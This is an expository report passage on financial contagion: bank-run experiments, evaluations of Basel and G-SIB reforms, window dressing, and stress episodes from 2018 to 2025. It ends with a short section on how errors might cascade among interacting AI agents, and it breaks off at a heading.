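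Two other experiments reached different results on whether fear spreads between banks with no financial links. Chakravarty, Fonseca and Kaplan (2014), in *An Experiment on the Causes of Bank Run Contagions*, found that depositors who could see withdrawals at another bank were influenced by them even when the two banks' finances were unrelated. Brown, Trautmann and Vlahu (2017), in *Understanding Bank-Run Contagion*, found that runs spread when depositors knew the banks had economic links, but not when they knew there were none. If the later result holds outside the laboratory, exposure limits could reduce panic as well as losses, provided that depositors know about the limits. If the earlier result holds instead, limits would do little to reduce panic. Neither experiment tested exposure limits, and participants risking small sums may not behave like the treasurers who decide whether to renew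 a loan of $500 million.

### Comparing rules without measuring a crisis

Simulations are most useful for ranking rules. If a researcher tests two limits on the same banks with the same shock, a mistake about the size of the shock affects both results and often leaves the ranking unchanged. A wrong assumption about how banks respond can change the ranking. In the Mexican study, a 10 percent limit between large banks was either nearly a complete solution or no better than the ordinary 25 percent limit, depending on the assumed response. A ranking is worth trusting when it holds under several assumptions about behaviour, as it did for the 10 percent limit on all banks.

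Simulations of interbank loans cannot estimate the size of a crisis avoided, because they assume that a bank fails and don't estimate how likely that is. The Mexican result that a limit saves 18 percent of banking assets is for the worst day in five years, after a hypothetical failure. If that failure had a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year, the limit would be worth twenty times as much as if the chance were 1 in 1,000, and the exposure data don't show which is more realistic. A regulator would also need to know how much fire sales and runs would add to the losses, whether the government would step in, and how much the lost lending would cost the economy.

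## Before-and-after studies of the reforms

Simulations can rank two rules on the same banks, but they can't show what banks did once the rules applied, so researchers have compared banks before and after the reforms. The international bodies that wrote the rules published evaluations of central clearing in 2018, of the rules for the largest banks in 2021, and of the Basel capital and liquidity standards in 2022. Academic economists have also compared G-SIBs with other large banks. These studies give good evidence that banks changed in the direction regulators wanted, but it is much harder to tell how much of the change the rules caused, or how much safer it made the system.

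### What the official evaluations compared

In 2018, the Financial Stability Board, the Basel Committee, and the international committees for payment systems (CPMI) and securities regulators (IOSCO) published an evaluation titled *Incentives to centrally clear over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives*. The evaluation surveyed firms in the market and compared the cost of clearing a trade with the cost of leaving it uncleared, including margin and capital. It concluded that the reforms together gave dealers and larger, more active clients a reason to clear. Other clients had weaker incentives and sometimes had trouble getting access to clearing, and a few bank-owned firms supplied most client clearing services.

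That helps explain why clearing spread, but it doesn't show that exposures fell. D'Erasmo and colleagues found that the total cleared can rise while the six largest American banks clear about the same share as before.

The Financial Stability Board (2021) evaluated the too-big-to-fail reforms, covering capital surcharges, extra loss-absorbing debt, closer supervision and resolution, which means winding up a failing bank without a disorderly collapse or a public rescue. Few banks had gone through resolution, so the Board relied on indirect evidence, including the losses investors seemed to expect if a bank failed. It concluded that the reforms had reduced moral hazard and systemic risk "without material side-effects", though some gaps remained.

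One sign of moral hazard is a funding advantage, the discount that lenders give a bank because they expect a government to rescue it. Suppose lenders think a bank has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, and that its failure would cost them half their money. If they expect no rescue, they charge an extra 0.5 percentage points of interest. If they are certain of a rescue, they charge nothing extra, so the advantage is 0.5 points. If new capital then cuts the chance of failure to 0.2 percent, the advantage shrinks to 0.1 points, even though lenders are still certain of a rescue. A shrinking advantage is therefore better evidence that investors see less risk than that they no longer expect rescues.

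In *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* (2021), the economist Martin Hellwig objected to the draft of this evaluation, the Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020). He argued that the draft treated equity only as a way to avoid bankruptcy and discourage risk-taking, and ignored the fact that a bank with ample equity has to sell less after a loss. For example, two banks might each have $100 million of assets, one with $5 million of capital and the other with $10 million. If each loses $1 million and wants to restore its ratio of capital to assets, the first has to sell $19 million of assets and the second only $9 million. Such sales push down prices for everyone, so the draft left out one of the main ways extra capital could limit contagion.

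The third evaluation, the Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022), had the strongest design. It used figures that the Committee had collected from banks since 2011, mostly ending in 2019, to check whether the banks furthest from the new requirements improved the most.

These banks did raise their CET1 ratios more than others, mainly by adding capital rather than cutting assets. The evaluators also looked at market-based measures, which use data such as share prices to estimate how likely a bank is to fail, or how much its distress would hurt the rest of the system. The measures of systemic risk improved after the reforms, and banks with higher capital ratios had lower systemic risk. Higher requirements for G-SIBs also reduced the systemic risk that investors saw in them. The evidence on individual banks' resilience was weaker, with only "some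 indication" that market-based measures improved more at banks that had started with low capital.

Comparing weak banks with strong ones does not fully establish whether the rules caused the improvement. Investors wanted banks that came out of the crisis with little capital to rebuild it, and those banks' losses were fading, so they would probably have improved more than their stronger rivals even without new rules. The evaluations controlled for general trends and other explanations, but no statistical control can completely separate a bank's shortfall under the new rules from its weakness after the crisis, because the two were largely the same.

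Results based on market prices also depend on the starting date. *Understanding Bank Risk through Market Measures* (Sarin and Summers, 2016) compared large banks before and after the crisis and found little sign in market prices that they had become much safer, despite much higher capital ratios. Sarin and Summers suspected that the banks' future business had lost value, leaving shareholders with less to lose and the banks with less value to absorb losses. Market prices are also an imperfect guide to systemic risk, because they showed little danger in 2006.

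None of the three evaluations measured exposures between large banks. The Basel Committee left out the large exposure limits because some countries had not introduced them by 2020, so the rule aimed most directly at contagion through debts had no official before-and-after test. The evaluators were also not independent, because they were judging their own institutions' work. A vice-president of Germany's central bank chaired the Financial Stability Board's group, and a task force of the Basel Committee evaluated Basel III. Both groups were open about the limits of their evidence.

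### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Nearly every large bank in the major economies came under the new rules within a few years, leaving no similar group of unaffected banks for comparison. The surcharges arrived alongside higher general capital requirements, liquidity rules, stress tests and resolution plans, so even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to any one of them.

Interest rates were also very low. Low rates support asset prices, help weak borrowers keep repaying and make investors more willing to hold risky securities, all of which make banks look safer. The Basel Committee acknowledged that its data came from a period of broadly stable economic conditions and low rates in most countries. Its results may not hold during high inflation or a deep recession.

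Crises are too rare to test the rules directly, so researchers also have to assume that measures such as capital and share prices change with the risk of a cascade.

### G-SIBs against other large banks

Difference-in-differences studies try to supply the missing comparison group by comparing the change in banks that a rule affected with the change in similar banks that it did not. In an invented example, G-SIBs' average CET1 ratio rises from 8 to 13 percent while that of other large banks rises from 9 to 12 percent. Low interest rates and the general Basel requirements affect both groups, so the researcher attributes only the extra 2 percentage points to G-SIB status. This inference is valid only if the two groups' ratios would have risen by the same amount without that status. Researchers usually check whether the ratios moved in parallel in earlier years.

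Several of these studies examine lending. Behn and Schramm (2020), in *The impact of G-SIB identification on bank lending*, used data on large corporate loans that several banks make together. They found no effect on G-SIBs' overall supply of credit, but the riskiness of G-SIBs' loans and borrowers fell substantially compared with those of other banks.

*GSIB surcharges and bank lending* (Favara, Ivanov and Rezende, 2021) used US records of individual corporate loans. Banks with higher surcharges cut their lending to a company relative to its other lenders. The companies made up the difference by borrowing elsewhere, so their total borrowing did not fall.

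This result also exposes a weakness of the method. Suppose G-SIBs lend $5 billion less because of the surcharge and other banks lend $5 billion more to the same customers. Those customers borrow as much as before, but a researcher who treated the other banks as unaffected would compare the two groups and estimate a $10 billion cut, twice the actual reduction in G-SIB lending.

For contagion, the error is in the opposite direction. If a G-SIB becomes less likely to fail, the banks that lend to it become safer too, and many of them are in the comparison group. The difference between the groups then understates the benefit. If a surcharge made every bank equally safer, comparing banks with one another would show no effect.

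Another difficulty is that regulators phased in the surcharges from 2016 to 2019, years after the first list of G-SIBs. Banks may have begun to adjust as soon as they saw the list, so a study that starts in 2016 could miss much of their response.

### Window dressing

One response to G-SIB status is easier to date, because ten of the thirteen indicators behind a bank's score are measured on a single day, the end of its financial year. The other three (payments, underwriting and trading volume) are totals for the whole year.

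The Basel Committee's consultation paper *Global systemically important banks* (March 2024) reported evidence of window dressing, in which banks temporarily shrink their year-end amounts to lower their scores. An accompanying working paper on derivatives and repos by Naylor, Corrias and Welz attributed around half of the year-end contractions it observed to window dressing by global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. The other half presumably has ordinary seasonal causes. An analyst quoted in Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* said that the extent of the practice had long been unclear, and that companies outside finance may also window dress their balance sheets for investors.

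Window dressing can put banks in the wrong surcharge band. It also penalises banks that don't do it, because scores depend on each bank's share of world totals. Suppose an honest bank holds 2 percent of the world total for one indicator, which gives it 200 points for that indicator. If every other bank cuts its own figure by 10 percent at year-end, the honest bank's share rises to 2.2 percent and its points to about 222. If all the banks cut by 10 percent, nobody's score changes, but customers still find it harder to borrow or trade in the last days of the year. The Basel Committee (2024) called window dressing "unacceptable" in its press release and said that it could disrupt financial markets.

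The Committee proposed replacing year-end figures with averages over the year. It preferred averages of daily figures but asked for views on averages of month-end or quarter-end figures. The table compares these measures for a hypothetical bank that normally has €500 billion of repos and cuts them to €400 billion for ten days.

| Method | Reported figure if the bank shrinks only at year-end (€ billion) | If it shrinks at the end of every quarter (€ billion) |
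|---|---|---|
| Year-end figure | 400 | 400 |
| Average of quarter-ends | 475 | 400 |
| Average of month-ends | 492 | 467 |
| Daily average | 497 | 489 |

Quarter-end averaging makes window dressing more costly because the bank has to do it four times a year, but a bank that does so keeps the whole benefit. Daily averaging leaves almost nothing to gain from window dressing.

The *Consultation response* from three industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, opposed daily and monthly averaging. The associations said banks' reporting systems work quarterly, checking the data more often would require large investments, and rushed figures could be less reliable. They recommended quarter-end averages, which many banks could already produce. The Committee had tried to limit the cost by asking banks to submit their averages only once a year, and by considering less frequent averaging for smaller banks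 and for indicators that are hard to value.

The associations also disputed the evidence, saying that the result for repos missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance and that the model for derivatives explained too little of the variation in the data. The first point is a fair reason for caution about repos. The second is weaker, because a model can leave most of the variation unexplained and still estimate one effect correctly.

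They also offered other explanations. Clients reduce risk before the holidays, governments issue fewer bonds, and banks regularly compress their derivatives for reasons unrelated to the score. These causes are real, but they are consistent with an estimate that attributes only half of the contraction to window dressing.

Their most striking argument was that window dressing hardly pays. To lower its score by one point, they said, a bank would have to cut its total exposures by €51 billion. But other figures in the same response point the other way, because one loan can count under several indicators. Suppose a bank lets €30 billion of loans to foreign banks lapse and uses the money to repay €30 billion it had borrowed from foreign banks:

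| Indicator | Amount worth one point (€ billion) | Points saved |
|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | 51 | 0.6 |
| Claims on financial firms | 15 | 2.0 |
| Debts to financial firms | 15 | 1.9 |
| Cross-border claims | 25 | 1.2 |
| Cross-border debts | 21 | 1.4 |
| Total | | 7.1 |

A bank with €3 trillion of exposures could do this by shrinking by about 1 percent. A seven-point reduction does not help a bank in the middle of a band, but it could move a bank just above a boundary into a lower band. The incentive is therefore strong for a few banks each year and absent for most, and an average across all G-SIBs would hide this difference.

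The associations also asked the Committee to stop counting centrally cleared derivatives in the complexity category. Moving a trade to a clearing house currently does not lower a bank's score in that category, although other rules encourage banks to do so. Excluding those trades would make the rules more consistent, but the score would then not reflect the concentration of trades at clearing houses.

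On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments on window dressing and a consultation on a review of the scoring method. Its 2024 proposal would have first used averages in the assessment of end-2026 data, so even on that timetable no G-SIB list published so far would have used them. The Federal Reserve's separate proposal for American banks also includes averaging.

Another possible change would raise the size at which banks outside the main sample must publish their indicators, from €200 billion of exposures to €350 billion. That could exempt 24 banks, or 60 percent of the group (Walker 2026, *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*). These banks' figures do not affect any bank's score, but researchers would lose public data on some of the large banks they could compare with G-SIBs.

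Window dressing also makes before-and-after comparisons less reliable, because part of any fall in G-SIBs' year-end figures relative to other banks' may reverse in January. Relative scores also don't show growth in the world totals behind the indicators. According to GFMA, IIF and ISDA, a ten-year review by the Basel Committee found that these totals had risen by an average of 42 percent. A bank whose score stayed the same over that period could have grown by about 42 percent in euros, before adjusting for inflation.

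### Slower lending and the move to non-banks

Critics predicted that the main cost of the reforms would be less credit. The Basel Committee found no robust evidence of this, and only some indication that banks with low initial CET1 or liquidity ratios increased their lending more slowly than others. Total bank lending grew in most countries. Banks' cost of capital fell, especially for those that had started with the least capital. Investors may have rewarded these banks for becoming safer, as the evaluators suggested, but falling interest rates and recovery from the crisis would have had a similar effect. These findings and the two studies of G-SIB lending suggest that the cost to borrowers was small, at least while interest rates were low.

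Bank lending figures can't show whether business moved outside the banking system. Non-banks, which include pension funds, insurers, hedge funds and specialist lenders, now hold about half of the world's financial assets. Their share has grown since the crisis, but growing pension savings and rising stock prices would have increased it even without any change in bank rules.

Research on American mortgages has come closer to isolating the effect of regulation. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, found that non-banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, and grew more where local banks faced tighter regulatory constraints. Using a model of the market, they attributed roughly 60 percent of the growth to regulation and 30 percent to better technology. The regulatory constraints included lawsuits over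 past mortgages as well as capital rules, so the 60 percent does not measure the effect of G-SIB surcharges. The study is still strong evidence that tighter rules on banks can move a large market to lenders outside those rules.

The official evaluations contain less about this. The Financial Stability Board's report covered non-banks mainly in relation to the largest banks, according to *Financial Stability Board Publishes Evaluation of Too Big to Fail Reforms*, a summary by the credit union association WOCCU. The Basel Committee's study excluded indirect effects, such as those on trading in financial markets.

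Banks can remain exposed to the risk of a loan that moves to a non-bank, because a mortgage company without depositors usually borrows from banks to make its loans. Suppose a bank stops making $100 million of mortgages and instead lends $85 million to a mortgage company that makes them. The company's owners take the first $15 million of losses, which protects the bank. But the bank has replaced hundreds of small exposures with one large exposure to a company that may depend on short-term funding from several banks. If those banks all refuse to renew their loans, the company may have to sell its mortgages in a fire sale.

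## How the rules held up in market stress since 2018

The official evaluations rely mostly on data from fairly calm years. Since 2018, several shocks have imposed large losses and sudden demands for cash on clearing houses and big banks. These shocks are a harder test of the rules, although governments, central banks or an exchange stepped in to end several of them early.

### One electricity trader, September 2018

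Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded on his own account, had bet that electricity prices in Germany and the Nordic countries would move closer together. Weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy pushed them apart. On 10 September 2018 he could not pay in full a margin call from Nasdaq Clearing, the Swedish clearing house where he was a member. It declared him in default the next morning.

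Nasdaq Clearing auctioned his portfolio among four other members. The winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond his collateral, according to *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), a Bank for International Settlements note. Nasdaq Clearing's own capital covered the first €7 million. The other €107 million came from a €166 million fund that commodities members had paid into, so one private trader's default used up almost two thirds of it. The members then had two business days to cover the loss or face default themselves, Reuters reported.

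Clearing worked here as its designers intended, and the loss went no further, but the margin was a weak point. Nasdaq Clearing's formula covered 99.2 percent of two-day price moves over the previous year, slightly more than the international minimum of 99 percent, and added a quarter of the year's largest move. It then halved the total, on the assumption that German and Nordic prices would keep moving together. If the German and Nordic halves of the bet each needed €10 million of margin, Aas would have posted €10 million in total, and a €10 million loss on each half would have left €10 million uncovered. He also posted no extra margin for holding a large part of a shrinking market.

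Lehman's far larger swap portfolio had used up only about a third of its margin, because it was fairly balanced and traded in an even larger market. The Swedish regulator Finansinspektionen's decision notice, *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*, lists insufficient margin calls among deficiencies that "could have had a very serious impact on the financial system". An appeal court later cut the fine from 300 million to 250 million kronor.

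### The dash for cash, March 2020

The pandemic was a much larger shock, and it started outside the financial system. In late February 2020 investors sold shares and bought government bonds, as they usually do in a panic. From about 11 March they sold government bonds too, because they wanted cash.

Clearing houses added to the demand for cash. *Review of margining practices* (2022), a joint study by the Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO, found that clearing houses' daily variation margin calls rose from about $25 billion in February 2020 to $140 billion on 9 March. The collateral they held grew by $415 billion, roughly 40 percent, over the month. Clearing houses had tools to keep initial margin from jumping in volatile markets, but these seem to have delayed the increase by only a few days. Initial margin on uncleared derivatives hardly moved, because the standard model for it is designed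 to respond slowly.

Members could pay their margin calls. Even at the harder-hit banks and brokers in the survey, margin payments stayed below 2.5 percent of liquid resources. Their clients had more trouble, especially the small ones. The share of clients who found margin calls impossible to predict rose from 14 percent in February to 26 percent in March.

The worst damage was in the market for US government bonds. Hedge funds had bought Treasuries with borrowed money and sold Treasury futures against them, to profit from small price differences. When Treasuries fell relative to futures, the funds lost money, faced margin calls and in some cases could not renew their loans. They unwound almost $90 billion of these trades in March 2020, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020). Foreign holders sold almost $300 billion of Treasuries,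 net of purchases, and the sales overwhelmed the dealers who normally buy. None of the three rules applies to American money market funds that lend to companies and banks. Investors pulled $125 billion, about 11 percent of assets, out of these funds, compared with 14 percent in about a week in 2008.

Central banks then intervened on an unprecedented scale. The assets of G7 central banks grew by $7 trillion in eight months, compared with about $3 trillion in the year after Lehman failed. The Federal Reserve's promise to buy corporate bonds was enough to start lowering their interest premium. The premium began to fall on 23 March, when the Fed announced the purchases, although it did not start buying the bonds in the open market until 12 May. Authorities also loosened the rules. Several let banks exclude their central bank reserves from the leverage ratio, which limits a bank's total assets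 relative to its capital, and the Basel Committee delayed its final standards by a year.

The Financial Stability Board concluded that banks and clearing houses had absorbed the shock, with help from the post-crisis reforms, and that lenders did not stop trusting banks as they had in 2008. It also concluded that, without central bank intervention, it was "highly likely" that the stress would have worsened significantly. International bodies published their final reports on margin in January 2025, almost five years after the shock, according to IOSCO's *Global standard-setting bodies publish three Final Reports on margin* (2025).

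### One client at several banks, March 2021

Archegos Capital Management invested the personal fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It used total return swaps, in which a bank pays the client any gain on a share and the client pays the bank any loss. The bank buys the shares to hedge, expecting to break even whichever way the price moves. Archegos therefore had the gains and losses of a very large shareholder without appearing on any list of shareholders. As a family investment firm, it was also exempt under American rules from the reports that hedge funds file.

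Archegos ran out of cash in the week of 22 March 2021, when a few of the stocks it had bet on fell. It told its banks on 25 March that it had $120 billion of positions and only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money. The banks refused to wait while it sold its positions slowly, and on 26 March they began selling the shares they had bought as hedges. Two of the stocks fell more than 27 percent that day. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion, Nomura $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley and UBS $0.9 billion each, and Mitsubishi UFJ $0.3 billion, according to *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), a study by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator.

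Credit Suisse had known about the danger for months. The *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which outside lawyers wrote for a committee of the bank's board, found that the bank had cut Archegos's margin on swaps from an average of 20 percent to 7.5 percent in 2019 to keep its business. The margin was also fixed in dollars, so if Archegos posted $7.5 million on a $100 million position and the shares doubled, the bank would still hold only $7.5 million against a $200 million position.

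In August 2020, the bank estimated that it could lose almost $530 million if Archegos defaulted, against a limit of $20 million. Staff had also found that losses in a market crash would far exceed a separate limit, so they tested Archegos against a milder scenario. In early 2021 the bank raised both limits. The next table shows the margin in the last weeks.

| Step in February and March 2021 | $ million |
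|---|---|
| Extra margin due if the bank's existing rules for Archegos's shares had also covered its swaps | 3,000 |
| Extra margin the credit risk department suggested | 1,000 |
| Extra margin the bank asked for | 750 |
| Extra margin Archegos agreed to, mostly money already at the bank | 500 |
| Further request a senior committee planned if talks stalled | 250 |
| Cash the bank paid out to Archegos from 11 to 19 March | 2,400 |

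Archegos's default tested the large exposure limit, and in one sense the limit held. Credit Suisse's loss was about a tenth of its Tier 1 capital, so the default did not come close to bankrupting it. But the limit did little to restrain the position. For derivatives, it counts roughly what the bank would lose if the client defaulted at current prices, plus an allowance for price changes, rather than the full size of the positions, which was $20 billion for Archegos at Credit Suisse. Shares that the bank holds as a hedge cancel out against the swap. Both calculations assume that the bank can sell the shares near the market price after the client fails, which was impossible because several banks held the same shares for Archegos.

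Other rules did not apply to Archegos either. The clearing mandate did not cover swaps on individual shares. In March 2021, international standards required initial margin on uncleared derivatives only between groups that each had more than €750 billion of them. A clearing house handling all of Archegos's swaps could have added up its positions, and so could a regulator. ESMA's study, published a year later, found from trades reported by European banks that Archegos's positions rose steeply in February 2021 and that five stocks made up 80 percent of its bets on rising prices.

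The losses did not spread further, which ESMA attributed to calm markets and the banks' adequate capital. No government or central bank had to help. In December 2024, the Basel Committee rewrote its guidance on the risk that counterparties fail. The old version, from 1999, was itself a response to the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, according to PYMNTS's *Basel Committee Debuts Credit Risk Guidelines for Banks*.

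### The cancelled nickel trades, March 2022

Firms that sell nickel futures lose money and face margin calls when the price rises. If they buy back their contracts to stop the losses, they push the price up further. Large holders had bet that the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange (LME) would fall, but it began to climb on 4 March 2022. The table shows the price and the loss for a hypothetical firm that had sold 10,000 tonnes at $30,000 a tonne.

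| London time | Price per tonne | Firm's loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March, 7.16am | $37,000 | 70 |
| 7 March, close | $50,300 | 203 |
| 8 March, 4.49am | $60,000 | 300 |
| 8 March, 5.44am | $70,000 | 400 |
| 8 March, 6.08am | $101,365 | 714 |
| 8 March, 6.33am | $80,010 | 500 |

The London Metal Exchange had automatic price bands that rejected trades too far from recent prices. Staff in Hong Kong, who ran the market overnight, had learned to treat the bands as a guard against typing errors and faulty algorithms. They widened the bands as the price rose and switched them off at about 4.49am, according to the *Final Notice* (2025) in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the exchange £9.2 million. They did not tell senior managers, who found out a day or so later.

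The margin call on the morning of 7 March was already a record $5.1 billion. At a price of $80,000, the next would have been about $20 billion. The LME said in court that at least seven clearing members could have defaulted, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. *Central clearing and trade cancellation* (Heilbron, 2024), a paper from the US Treasury's research office, estimates that 12 of 45 members were at risk and that their defaults could have exhausted the default fund.

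The LME never made that call. It suspended trading at 8.15am and cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion according to Stephenson Harwood's *London Metal Exchange wins High Court ruling over cancelled nickel trades*, a law firm's summary. Elliott and Jane Street, two trading firms whose trades it had cancelled, lost their case in the High Court in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal rejected Elliott's appeal in October 2024, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024).

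The London Metal Exchange (LME) avoided member defaults in the March 2022 nickel crisis by cancelling trades that clearing is supposed to guarantee. People who had sold at high prices bore the cost, and the default fund was never tested, so the lack of defaults is not evidence that central clearing worked. The FCA found that the largest cause of the price rise was the interaction between the exchange and large off-exchange contracts that the LME could not see. The LME now collects weekly reports on such contracts.

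### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, was too small to be covered by the Federal Reserve's limits on exposures to single counterparties, and it was not a G-SIB. It had invested heavily in government-backed bonds when interest rates were low. By the end of 2022, higher rates had cut about $15 billion from the market value of the bonds it planned to hold to maturity, a loss almost as large as its shareholders' equity. Accounting rules let it record those bonds at cost, so its CET1 ratio was still about 12 percent. The exposure limits would not have helped even if they had applied, because they exempt government debt and do not address the risk of rising interest rates.

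Most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the insurance limit. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for about $100 billion more by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank. Together these requests came to about 85 percent of its deposits. The Federal Reserve's own review mainly blamed the bank's managers, but it also blamed slow supervisors and the loosening of rules for banks of this size after 2018.

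After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, investors looked for other banks with the same weaknesses. Regulators closed Signature Bank two days later. Eleven large banks placed $30 billion of deposits in First Republic to restore confidence, but it failed on 1 May. Neither Signature nor First Republic failed because it had lent to Silicon Valley Bank. The government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, including uninsured ones. The Federal Reserve also began lending to banks against government-backed bonds at face value, so banks could raise cash without selling the bonds at the losses that had frightened depositors.

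Credit Suisse was a G-SIB with a 1 percent international surcharge. At the end of 2022 its CET1 ratio was 14.1 percent, and it held well over the required amount of liquid assets. But it had lost money and clients' trust through years of scandals, including Archegos, and customers had withdrawn more than CHF 100 billion of deposits in the last quarter of 2022. The American bank failures started another run. An emergency credit line of up to CHF 50 billion from the Swiss central bank did not stop it, and on 19 March 2023 the government announced that UBS would buy the bank for CHF 3 billion. Central bank lending to Credit Suisse peaked at CHF 168 billion, and the government agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses.

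The surcharge and related capital rules protected some of Credit Suisse's creditors. Authorities wrote off CHF 16 billion of bonds designed to absorb losses, and ordinary lenders and depositors lost nothing. But holding more capital than required did not prevent the run, and the reported capital ratio may have overstated the group's strength. In December 2024 a Swiss parliamentary inquiry criticised the supervisor for a 2017 concession without which the group's main bank would have fallen short of its capital requirements.

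The outcome also casts doubt on the plans for winding up a G-SIB without a public rescue. The Financial Stability Board's review concluded that the Swiss authorities could have used those plans. They chose a takeover with public support, partly because they feared the effect on markets, so the plans remain untested on a G-SIB. The takeover also left Switzerland with one much larger G-SIB instead of two.

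### Channels the models had left out

In these episodes, much of the trouble reached solvent firms that needed cash at once, whereas the network models usually start with a bank that cannot pay its debts. Eisenberg and Noe's equation ignores the timing of payments, so it counts a firm as solvent if its hedge will eventually cover its loss. In practice, that firm can default the same morning if it cannot find the cash. British pension funds had this problem in September 2022, when they sold government bonds to meet collateral calls on their derivatives. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral of forced sales.

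The models also leave out the banks' clients. *Evaluating market risk from leveraged derivative exposures* (Jukonis, European Central Bank) traces how a shock spreads through these clients. Prices fall, banks demand margin, some heavily indebted clients can't pay, and the banks sell those clients' positions, which lowers the value of similar positions at other banks. That is close to what happened with Archegos. Regulators still lack much of the data such models need. The Basel Committee (2024) said that data gaps hinder the measurement of banks' links with non-banks.

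The models should also include clearing houses. *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets* (2018) argues that regulators should assess clearing houses and large banks together, because stress at one can feed back to the other. Heath and colleagues did include clearing houses in their simulations, but these apply the rules as written and never cancel trades when the margin call is too large.

The 2023 runs spread because depositors left banks that seemed to have the same problem as those already hit. The model by Arinaminpathy and colleagues includes a general loss of confidence, but that loss is no greater for banks with large hidden losses and uninsured depositors.

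The models' most unrealistic assumption may be that institutions obey their own limits. Credit Suisse kept trading with Archegos through nearly a year of limit breaches, the LME's staff turned off its price bands, and Nasdaq Clearing halved a margin requirement that would otherwise have been adequate or close to it. A structural rule is easy to check, but it offers little protection if the people in charge grant an exception whenever it starts to bind.

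### Did the rules prevent a cascade?

Since the reforms, no large bank's default has brought down another. Supporters of the reforms can argue that this was not just luck. Before 2020, many of the largest banks had far more capital than in 2007. In March 2020, people and companies treated them as a safe place for cash, and deposits at American banks rose by about $476 billion that month. Unlike in 2008, governments did not have to buy shares in the largest banks. Clearing members also met the peak margin call of 9 March before central banks took their first major coordinated action, on 15 March.

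The opposing argument is that public authorities intervened heavily in the most dangerous episodes, so nobody saw how the rules would have performed alone. A rescue is a confounder because it could also have prevented a cascade. Suppose that a large shock followed by a rescue ends without a cascade 99 times out of 100 if the rules work, and 90 times out of 100 if they don't. Someone who started out 50 percent confident that the rules work would become only about 52 percent confident after seeing such a shock pass. If there were no rescue, and the chances were 90 and 45 out of 100, the same outcome would raise that confidence to 67 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how ten rescued crises can be less informative than two that authorities left alone.

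The episodes without a rescue were Nasdaq Clearing and Archegos, with losses of €114 million and about $10 billion. They are good evidence that clearing and stronger capital can absorb isolated losses of that size. They provide little evidence about what would happen if several large banks were in trouble at once, which is when the models predict that dense networks become dangerous.

Two later shocks come closer to a fair test of the rules. On 5 August 2024 Japan's Nikkei index fell 12.4 percent, and on 3 and 4 April 2025 American shares lost about a tenth of their value after President Trump announced new tariffs. Margin calls rose sharply both times, but no large bank or clearing house failed, and central banks made no emergency purchases. However, both shocks were short, and policy changes helped to end them. A deputy governor of the Bank of Japan promised on 7 August not to raise interest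 rates while markets were unstable, and Trump paused most of the tariffs on 9 April.

Rescues may also affect how firms prepare for the next crisis. The Financial Stability Board warned in 2020 that firms might manage their own cash less carefully if they expected central banks to step in again. The absence of a cascade would then partly reflect confidence in future rescues, and the system could be more fragile than its record suggests if a rescue came late or not at all.

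## What is known about cascades among AI agents

There is much less evidence about cascades among AI agents than about contagion among banks and clearing houses, which have gone through several real shocks since 2018. Most of the evidence on agents comes from experiments with three to a few dozen agents, and most of those experiments date from 2025 and 2026. The public evidence on deployed systems consists mainly of short outage reports.

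### How agents come to depend on one another

The most visible dependency is one agent calling another. Suppose a retailer's pricing agent asks a supplier's agent for a cost and gets it in the wrong currency. The pricing agent sets the shop price from it, an advertising agent announces the price, and an ordering agent buys stock to meet the demand, though none of these three made a mistake itself.

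Agents also share base models, the large language models that companies build them on. Suppose three agents check every invoice, and each misses one fraud in ten. If their misses are independent, one fraud in a thousand gets past all three. If they run on the same model and miss the same frauds, one in ten does.

Agents also depend on the same tools and providers. A network failure at one cloud company can stop agents that answer customers, write software and schedule deliveries at hundreds of firms at once, even if those agents have never contacted each other.

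Common data can do the same, and agents can also copy its errors into new sources. If a public database lists the wrong dose for a drug, a pharmacy's agent and a hospital's agent may both repeat it. If one of them then posts the dose on a web page, a third agent will find two sources that agree.

Agents can also react to the same signal. If a thousand purchasing agents see a price start to rise and all buy early, they cause the shortage they were trying to avoid. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a similar effect in an electricity grid, where trading agents that follow the same prices move together and make the market more volatile.

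Two classifications help to sort these cases. Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists risk factors, including network effects and destabilising dynamics. In network effects, a small change in some agents or their connections dramatically changes the whole group's behaviour. In destabilising dynamics, agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops, as the purchasing agents did. Darius and colleagues use narrower categories, such as the mismanagement of shared resources, systems that are unsafe although each agent is safe, and "strong coupling", in which agents trust one another and so copy harmful behaviour.

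They keep strong coupling separate from agents independently reaching the same wrong conclusion. The distinction matters because cutting the links between agents stops them from copying each other but doesn't fix a flaw in a model they all use. Neither classification includes an estimate of how likely any of these failures is or how much damage it would do. Darius and colleagues worked from existing research and two scenarios of their own.

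### Where the bank picture fits and where it fails

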